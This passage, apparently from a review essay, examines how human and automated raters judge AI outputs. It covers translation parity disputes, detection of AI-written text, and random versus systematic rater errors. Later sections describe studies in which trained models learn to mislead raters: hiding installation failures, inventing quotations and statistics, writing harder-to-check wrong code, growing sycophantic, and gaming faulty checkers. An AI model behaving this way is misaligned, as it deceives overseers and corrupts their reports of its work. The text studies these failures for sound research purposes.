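B makes half as many errors as A in every row. But an evaluation that worked well for the first pair of systems would almost certainly show no difference between the last pair.

If raters also reject a share F of correct outputs, h − F replaces h in the formula. Raters who reject correct and incorrect outputs equally often therefore give no information about errors, however many comparisons they make. Random mistakes in recording choices shrink δ further.

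Real raters who see no error may also pick the text whose style they prefer, rather than choosing at random. In the last row of the table, raters find no difference in errors in about 96% of pairs. If they pick A in just 51% of those pairs for its style, A wins overall, and extra comparisons only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### What untrained readers noticed in 2021

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker read five texts. Workers judging a mix of human text and text by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were right 57.9% of the time. Those judging a mix of human text and text by its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing, but were about as confident as the GPT-2 group.

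In a sample of the workers' explanations, 47% of the comments were about form, such as spelling and style, and 25% were about content. Some workers cited the same feature to support opposite conclusions. One worker thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story.

The researchers tried three kinds of brief training on new groups. The most effective kind used three practice texts with the answers explained. It raised overall accuracy only slightly, to 55%, and made no significant difference for stories, news or recipes taken separately. It also doubled the share of comments about content, which is a more sensible thing to look at.

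These figures show that a score near 50% may reflect how raters read as well as how the model writes. They don't measure how many errors the workers would have caught, because the workers were judging authorship. Both models are also long obsolete. Clark and colleagues recommended judging whether a text is useful to its readers instead of whether it seems human.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

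*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately they conveyed the original. The system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5.

The researchers defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, so a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. Their test could detect small differences. With at least 1,827 ratings per system, it separated Microsoft's output from a translation that averaged only 1.7 points lower. But the workers saw one sentence at a time, so they could penalize only problems visible within a single sentence.

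Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole articles. Excluding ties, they judged that the human translation conveyed the original better in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons and 104 of 178 article comparisons. Only the article result was statistically significant. In one six-sentence article, the system gave an app three different names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Raters could see that the names didn't match only when they had the whole article.

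With 189 comparisons, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split but will often miss a smaller one, so the sentence result is weak evidence on its own. The change from 45.5% to 58.4% is more informative. If the ratings were independent, a shift that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But only four translators rated accuracy in each condition, so the ratings may not be independent.

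*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, a 2020 follow-up by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, examined two more weaknesses. Two professional translators ranked the human version significantly higher, while three language-technology researchers saw no significant difference. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences had also been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and on those sentences the system did about as well as the human. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which reported both findings earlier, cautions that they rest on five evaluators and one language direction.

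In the follow-up, a bilingual co-author who didn't know where each translation came from found at least one error in 118 of 150 machine-translated sentences and 81 of the human-translated ones. Detecting this difference would take about 200 sentence comparisons if raters caught 80% of those errors, and about 1,400 if they caught 30%.

A second professional translation had errors in 103 of the 150 sentences, often because it left out part of the meaning. Professionals comparing whole articles judged the first human translation more accurate than the second by 64% to 27%, and more accurate than the machine translation by a narrower 52% to 37%. Whether a system reaches human parity therefore depends partly on which human translation it is compared with.

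The largest of these studies, by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, compared kinds of raters and ways of rating on the same translations. Crowd workers and professionals gave scores from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per passage. A major error usually cost 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a completely garbled passage 25. These are the averages for some of the English-to-German translations:

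| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Error points (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' scores differ by less than half a point from best to worst, while the professionals' differ by nearly two. The crowd workers also rated the best machine system above the paraphrased human translation, in which linguists had deliberately moved away from the obvious wording. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check. If so, collecting more ratings would not remove this bias.

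Freitag and colleagues treat the errors marked by professionals as the standard, which assumes the professionals were right. The two groups of professionals, which had no members in common, ranked the systems similarly. This supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that the groups shared the same preferences.

The 2018 claim therefore looks premature, but better tests no longer reliably favour human translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score them. Two AI systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, outscored the professional human translation in all four versions of the test. When the raters saw three translations at once, Gemini scored 83.2, Algharb 82.6 and the human translation 81.3. The test used only 97 passages and one human translation, and another translator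 might have done better.

### Indistinguishable to students, obvious to frequent users

Recent studies seem to disagree sharply about how well people can tell AI writing from human writing. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected game-theory problems written by professors and by OpenAI's GPT-5, and had another model rewrite them all in one style. Sixty-seven students who had taken game theory each classified 40 problems as human-written or AI-written. They were right 50.9% of the time. They labelled 45.0% of the AI problems and 43.1% of the human ones as AI-written, which gives a d′ of about 0.05.

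The researchers then pooled all 2,680 classifications and compared the students' answers with randomly shuffled labels. Only 1.4% of the shuffles matched the answers as well as the true labels did, so the researchers concluded that the two sets of problems differed. This result is weaker than it looks, because the shuffled labels matched only 48.8% of the answers on average. The students' accuracy was 0.9 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and people who were guessing would do at least that well about 18% of the time. By the formula above, confirming an excess of that size would take about 24,000 classifications.

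A simple statistical classifier provides better evidence that the sets differ. Using nine features such as word counts, it correctly identified the source of 67% to 70% of problems it hadn't been trained on. The most consistent difference was that human-written problems had longer solutions relative to the length of the problem, so they seem to require more reasoning per word of set-up. This could matter to students, but Golub and colleagues stress that they measured whether the problems differ, not which are better.

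Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, got nearly the opposite result with 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI models. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong on one article, although they had no training or feedback and some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised. On the first 60 articles, these five flagged on average 92.7% of the AI texts and about 3% of the human ones as AI-written (d′ of about 3.3). Four people with little such experience flagged 57% of the AI texts and about 52% of the human ones (d′ of about 0.1), and were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

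Five people are too few to show that frequent users in general are this good. The researchers found one excellent judge in their first group and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. One of the five caught none of the 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written and disguised, but the vote didn't show this because the other four made up for it.

The two studies are compatible, because the frequent users relied heavily on stylistic cues that Golub and colleagues had removed. They looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI models do, so they could treat an error as a sign of a human author. Their success at this task is therefore weak evidence of how well they would find false statements.

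### What each remedy changes

The formula can be used to compare ways of restoring a lost difference. The hardest case above, with error rates of 10% and 5% and a detection rate of 30%, serves as an example.

| Change | Effect in the model | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | about 35,000 |
| Raters catch twice as many errors | h rises to 60% | about 8,700 |
| Harder items double both error rates | a − b rises to 10 points | about 8,700 |
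| Harder items double both error rates but halve detection | h(a − b) stays the same | about 35,000 |
| Raters record a tie instead of guessing | Guesses no longer add noise | about 1,500 |

Asking raters to mark errors can raise h because they have to look for specific faults. It also has much the same benefit as allowing ties, since raters who find no errors can leave the text unmarked. When Zouhar and colleagues gave translators clearer guidelines and a tutorial, the translators marked an average of 3.5 errors per passage, up from 2.8.

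Showing raters three translations side by side instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and made them agree more. But they also marked fewer errors per passage (1.5, down from 1.9), so the improved agreement probably came from more consistent scoring, not from catching more errors.

Harder test items help if they widen the gap between systems, and translation needs them. On the 2024 test set of WMT, the field's annual conference and competition, *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...". *North Small Translate* (2026) reports human ratings of one system on both the 2024 and 2026 sets. For widely used languages, the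 2024 set was much easier and nearly solved, although the raters and some details of the procedure differed.

Harder test items can widen the gap between two systems, but they also make errors harder for raters to catch, which can cancel the benefit. Items so hard that both systems nearly always fail would close the gap. A ranking based on unusually hard texts also may not hold for ordinary ones.

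Collecting more ratings changes only the sample size, n. This is the most predictable remedy but often the most expensive, because halving the difference between systems, δ, quadruples the number of ratings needed. Freitag and colleagues estimated that professionals marking errors would have to rate 951 passages per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to come close to the ranking from their full data. For a fixed number of ratings, rating a few sentences from each of many documents worked better than rating long passages from a few documents. WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare several systems' translations directly and to gradually reduce the ratings given to weaker systems, leaving more for the closest comparisons.

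Choosing better raters raises h and may also lower the false alarm rate. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study distinguished between translations that the crowd scored almost the same. Selection works only if it tests the skill the job needs. Someone who is good at recognizing chatbot prose may not notice when a German sentence mistranslates an English one.

Allowing ties looks helpful in the table, but only because the model assumes that raters admit when they see no difference. The professional translators comparing isolated sentences could declare a tie but did so only 9% of the time, even though their choices didn't significantly favour either side. Raters may be more willing to declare ties when asked narrower questions. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare translations separately for faithfulness, fluency and style, with ties allowed. The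 same raters declared the fewest ties when asked which translation was better overall. Agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.57 to 0.81, but the six systems included a clearly weaker one, which made some choices easy.

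## Random and systematic rater errors, and what a model learns from each

A random rater error has nothing to do with any feature of the output, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. A systematic rater error recurs whenever an output has some feature, as when raters accept any wrong answer that comes with a list of references. When researchers compare two systems, extra ratings average out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a taste that the raters share. The difference matters even more when a model is trained on the ratings, because the model can learn to produce a feature that raters wrongly reward, such as a list of references, while random errors aren't tied to any feature it could learn.

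### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and accidents unrelated to the answers flip each recorded choice with probability ε. The data show a choice of A either when the rater preferred A and no accident happened, or when the rater preferred B and one did:

observed preference = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

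observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If raters' choices are flipped at random with probability ε, the answer they would otherwise choose more often still wins most comparisons as long as ε is below one half. At one half, every comparison is a coin toss, and above it the ranking reverses. The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of the win rate's distance from one half, so random flips multiply that number by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

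| Choices flipped (ε) | Observed preference when the true one is 70% | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 66% | 1.56 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.25 times |
| 45% | 52% | 100 times |

The multiplier is accurate for close contests and somewhat too low for lopsided ones, where clean labels hardly vary.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, describes how random errors in accept-or-reject verdicts shrink the training signal, multiplying it by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. The same factor applies when raters compare two systems. If the factor is negative, training pushes the model the wrong way.

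In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed how much random error a network can tolerate. They used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. A network trained on the noisiest data still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly, although only about 11 in every 101 training labels were right, compared with about 10 if all the labels had been random.

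Their results also fit the inverse-square rule. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000. The total, including random labels, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The rule predicts a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.5. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved that with enough data, certain networks approach the best achievable accuracy if the random error rate is below 50% with two possible labels, or below 90% with ten.

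Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong labels more common than others. The network still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common. But the wrong labels depended only on which digit was shown, so the experiment didn't test errors caused by features of individual images, such as a rater labeling every 7 with a crossbar as a 4.

### Systematic errors add a signal of their own

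In a hypothetical example, two groups of raters judge the same 32 answers, of which 16 are right and 16 are wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones include references. One group gets a random quarter of its verdicts wrong. The other accepts every wrong answer that includes references and judges the rest correctly.

| Answers | Number | Accepted with random errors (on average) | Accepted with systematic errors |
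| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, with references | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Right, without references | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong, with references | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong, without references | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Both groups make eight mistakes, an error rate of 25%. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate is also the same, at 0.5.

A reward model trained on the randomly wrong verdicts learns that raters accept 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, whether or not the answers have references. A second reward model, trained on the systematically wrong verdicts, learns that raters accept every wrong answer that has references and no wrong answer that lacks them. A model trained on the second reward model's scores can then get the top score either by being right or by attaching references, and attaching references is probably easier. If the raters judged 32,000 answers instead of 32, the first reward model's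 estimates would become more accurate, but the second would only predict with more confidence that raters accept wrong answers with references.

The data with systematic errors is worse, but it would score higher on the usual quality checks. Two raters with the systematic error would agree on every answer, while two with independent random errors would agree on 62.5% of them. A reward model could predict every new verdict from the systematic group but at most 75% of those from the random group.

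*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how training enlarges a bias of this kind, in this case a tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the reward model scores all of these one point higher than the rest. The sycophantic share rises to 23% when β is 1 and to 69% when β is 3. If the share starts at 0.1%, it reaches only about 2% when β is 3, so a bias in the reward has little effect if the model almost never shows the behaviour. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tested.

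### What a majority vote can repair

If each of three independent raters is right with probability q, their majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 independent raters | Majority of 25 independent raters | Any number who all make the same mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78.4% | 98% | 70% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 15% | 40% |

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that with enough raters, a majority vote can be made as accurate as one likes, provided the raters are better than guessing on average. This does not hold for every group with good overall accuracy, because raters may be wrong more often than right on hard items. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on the easy 60% of items and 40% of the time on the remaining hard items. Their overall accuracy is 70%, but a majority of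 three reaches only 72.4%. A majority of 25 gets about 66%, which is worse than one rater, and with unlimited raters accuracy falls to 60%, because the vote is then wrong on every hard item.

A majority vote can also discard useful information. Most of Biro's physicians missed each error in the drafted patient messages, so a vote among them would have caught none. Recording how many physicians corrected each draft would keep more of that information, since a draft that six of 20 physicians corrected is more likely to contain an error than one that nobody corrected.

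Asking more raters the same question doesn't help when they share a mistake. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a training scheme can overcome noise by sampling people's answers more often, but that getting around a systematic error requires different questions. If an answer cites invented references, for example, one could ask raters whether the third reference supports the second sentence instead of whether the answer is right.

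### Why hard tasks may make mistakes coincide

Raters who know the answer to an easy question err mostly through inattention, and their lapses fall on different questions. On a hard question, raters may have little to judge by except how the answer looks, and its length, confident tone and references may mislead them all in the same way. Difficulty could therefore turn random error into systematic error. But raters who know they can't judge the answer might guess, which would keep their errors random.

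Raters can make mistakes on the same items without their errors being systematic. Two people who know the easy answers and guess on the hard ones will both make their mistakes on the hard ones. But on a two-choice question, guessers will be right about half the time, so if a large majority picks the wrong option, something is probably drawing them to it.

Some human results look like this, including the experts' unanimous verdict on the meiosis video, although leniency could explain that one. In *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018), crowd workers marked who sends and receives information in companies' privacy policies, among other details. After a majority vote, 160 errors remained. They fell into four main categories, so the workers' shared mistakes had a pattern, but neither the length of a passage nor its reading difficulty correlated strongly with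 accuracy. Any error that survives a majority vote is shared by definition, so these 160 don't show what proportion of all mistakes were shared.

People also often judge inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of these differences are presumably random error, though similar prompts can deserve different scores.

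The evidence on AI models is clearer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one or two models failed could inflate this figure. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result in which nine leading AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

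It is plausible that people's errors become more systematic as tasks get harder, but the human studies don't show that they do. None of them compares how often people's mistakes coincide at several levels of difficulty while adjusting for the higher error rate on hard items.

### Cheap labels and good labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between many unreliable labels and fewer reliable ones. Their unreliable labels came from a small language model and not from people, which makes this an early example of weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak one at $0.10, and trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. These are the best results at each budget for their basic method, averaged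 over three two-choice tasks:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With little money, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the model couldn't learn the task from a handful of correct ones. With more, it was better to add correct labels once further weak ones had stopped helping much. At the largest budget, weak labels weren't worth buying at all. We would expect this pattern if some of the small model's mistakes were systematic, because no number of weak labels would correct them. However, Mallen and Belrose didn't separate random from systematic errors, and a limited amount of training could produce a similar pattern.

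The trade-off also depends on what the model already knows. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini needed only ten correct labels to reach 92% accuracy, so weak labels were not the better choice at any budget.

### Training on errors of a known kind

More recent experiments control the errors directly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced some human ratings with random ones and trained reward models on the resulting data. On a test where guessing scores 50%, accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the ratings random, 72.2% with three-quarters random and 53.2% with all of them random. The paper also reports that "systematic" errors did almost no harm, but these were uniform shifts, such as an extra point for every answer, which leave the ranking unchanged. Errors that add a point to only some answers are damaging because they can change the ranking.

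Several groups have studied errors in reinforcement learning by replacing the rater with an automatic checker whose mistakes they can set exactly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs. They grouped each model's attempts by problem and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups. With 30% of groups reversed, the trained model scored about 2 points below one trained on correct results. The estimate is uncertain enough that the loss could be larger, and Plesner and colleagues stress that they didn't model persistent blind spots.

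In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with one deliberate fault at a time, either random or systematic. Random mistakes by the checker mostly just slowed learning. A checker that rejected every right answer written in English had the same effect, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the software that identified the language.

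Accepting wrong answers with a particular feature did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the models soon received a reward for nearly every attempt and stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report that when it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for training without errors. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write imitation Python code and make up the code's numerical output, whereas after "Certainly" it usually did ordinary, correct arithmetic. The harm therefore depended on what else the model tended to do when it produced the feature.

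A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse models. Some systematic errors did little harm because the model rarely produced the feature that triggered them and nothing else in training encouraged it. Using a perfect checker once every ten steps mostly fixed the cases where progress had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps.

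Egashira and colleagues planted these faults, and naturally occurring ones may be milder. In one case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, training on leaky software tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. Random errors can also be worse than the formula suggests. One model in the survey lost about 4 points when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, while another collapsed at 30%.

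Filtering out suspicious labels works less reliably when the errors depend on features of the items being labeled. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on preferences between pairs of movements, with 10% to 40% of the preferences reversed. When the reversals depended on features of the movements, a leading method for removing random noise did worse in most settings than methods that removed nothing. However, a few feature-dependent errors were easier to filter than random ones.

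### What human preference data contain

Real preference data probably contain both kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large public collection of human preferences, are noisy. If all of that noise were random, a model would need about 20 times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. But the 39% is a statistical estimate, not the result of people rechecking the labels, and some of the flagged labels may reflect real differences in taste. The paper also treats the noise as depending on the example, whereas the 20-fold figure assumes the same error rate for every example.

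Raters' preference for longer answers is well documented and may be a systematic error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that raters disproportionately choose longer answers and that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. But longer answers are sometimes better. In one study the paper cites, methods for removing the link between length and reward lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Correcting one bias can also shift the training pressure onto another. Length may not be the largest bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models standing in for human judges favoured answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time.

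Telling an AI judge to avoid a bias may not keep a reward model from learning it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences from an AI judge that followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Adding an explicit penalty for sycophancy greatly reduced how much the trained models' ratings of a text depended on whether the user liked it. Such a penalty can be added only for a bias that someone has already identified.

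### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons sensibly can also make systematic errors if the evidence is incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF for raters who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, the system installs software and the rater reads a log. The system can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the system never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

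The following numbers are invented. An installation succeeds half the time. A success scores 10 points, a visible failure −5 and no attempt 0. Suppressing errors subtracts a further point because it makes later problems harder to trace. The rater assumes any successful installation was ordinary. When the log is empty, the rater suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes the system made no attempt.

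| What the system does | True average value | Apparent value if the rater suspects 20% of silent logs | Apparent value if the rater suspects 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installs normally | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Standard RLHF finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which here is suppressing errors unless the rater suspects that more than 83% of silent logs hide a failure. More feedback wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of apparent value more precise.

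Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", in which the system looks better to the rater than an optimal system would, and the rater overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. They also describe the opposite problem, "overjustification", in which the system does worse at the task but reduces the rater's underestimation of it. For example, an installer may be silent when it succeeds, so a suspicious rater assumes that nothing happened. Training can then favour long logs that prove the work was done, even though the rater would prefer not to read them. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, compares inflation to a child sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification to a child carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents notice.

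The paper's main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The gap between apparent and true value is the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If training replaces the truly best behaviour with one that only looks best, apparent value rises and true value falls, so the gap widens. This means that the overestimate has grown (deceptive inflation), the underestimate has shrunk at the expense of the task (overjustification), or both.

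The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and the experiments use small artificial tasks with simulated raters. The theorem assumes a fairly capable rater, who weighs the possibilities consistently and never gets tired, but who doesn't know how the system tends to behave. A perfect reasoner who knew that would correctly estimate the average value of the system's behavior, and the system would have no incentive to mislead.

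Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm an exact model of what the rater believes. This led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the feedback was consistent with more than one set of values, and the system still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices can't reveal how much worse the rater considers an installation with suppressed messages.

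## How training on human approval changes the errors people miss

If a company measures how often its raters catch errors in a model's answers and then trains the model on the same raters' judgments, the measured rate may no longer hold. Training makes the answers that raters accept more common, and a wrong answer they accept earns the same reward as a right one. As a result, the errors that remain are increasingly the ones raters miss.

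In an invented example, raters accept 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong answers with an obvious fault, and 70% of wrong answers that look plausible. The two kinds of wrong answer start out equally common, so the miss rate is 40%. Training then follows the e^(βr) rule from Shapira and colleagues' idealized RLHF, where the reward r is the chance that raters accept the answer and the training strength β is 3.

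| | Right answers | Miss rate | Accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model often finds the right answer: before | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| After training | 76% | 61% | 15% |
| Model rarely finds the right answer: before | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| After training | 3% | 61% | 60% |

Training raises the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, by the same amount whether the model can find the right answer often or only rarely, although the raters judge each kind of answer exactly as they did before. When the model can often find the right answer, training mostly makes right answers more common, and raters approve fewer wrong ones overall. When it rarely can, nearly all of the extra approval comes from plausible errors.

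In this model, the miss rate rises with β at a rate equal to the variance in raters' chance of accepting each wrong answer. The effect depends on raters systematically missing some errors more often than others. If they missed every error equally often, training wouldn't change the miss rate. This effect is separate from the fall in detection when a better model stops making easy errors, which can happen without training on raters' judgments.

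### Three rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards: true correctness, human judgment (what a person with limited time decides), and the training reward, which is an automatic stand-in for human judgment. A model can learn to exploit the stand-in in ways that people easily notice, such as writing gibberish that scores well. The researchers tested whether the model would also get better at fooling real people, whose judgments it never saw during training.

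One task used questions about the long stories in QuALITY. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model, against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about these stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

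The other task was programming. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. In a pilot study, programmers judging programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with programmers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different programmers' verdicts.

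In the main study, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had screened out people who were careless or blindly agreed with the model, and they paid more for correct judgments. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

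| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in outputs that raters accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't come from a harder set of questions after training. The rates are based on roughly 100 questions per set-up. If one person judged each output, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points, and all three increases are larger.

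The 58.5% error rate is worse than guessing. About half of the trained model's answers were right, so a rater who accepted all of them would have been wrong about half the time. Leniency alone therefore can't explain the figure. It is some of the better evidence that people can do worse than chance at detecting errors, although the gap from 50% is small for a sample of 250 questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still made more mistakes, though with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

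Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions for each task. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This control suggests that most of the damage came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One supported option A at the start and option B at the end. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, so people could catch fewer of them by looking for contradictions. Errors in reasoning about causes also became subtler.

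The model invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and supported this with made-up quotations about how many billions open access would add to the British and American economies. Even if those figures were real, they wouldn't show that publishers gain anything. The rater accepted the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

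Training made the model's wrong programs harder to catch with programmers' usual checks. Programmers often looked first for code that might fail on an edge case, such as reading a position before the start of a list, and the trained model wrote less code like this. Its wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately), so programmers had to rely more on tests. In one case, a programmer found the fault in the original model's program just by reading it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed all three of the programmer's tests but only 32.6% of the full set, compared with 58.1% for the original program.

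The researchers also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on code from the RLHF-trained model.

### Stories that the models couldn't read

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the original code for the general reward model and also found that the training reward rose as accuracy slipped. But their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even the model they started from chose B for 88.5% of questions.

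They traced this to the inputs. The code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to fewer than 500 each. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument from only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. Since the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, making arguments sound better was almost the only way left to earn more reward.

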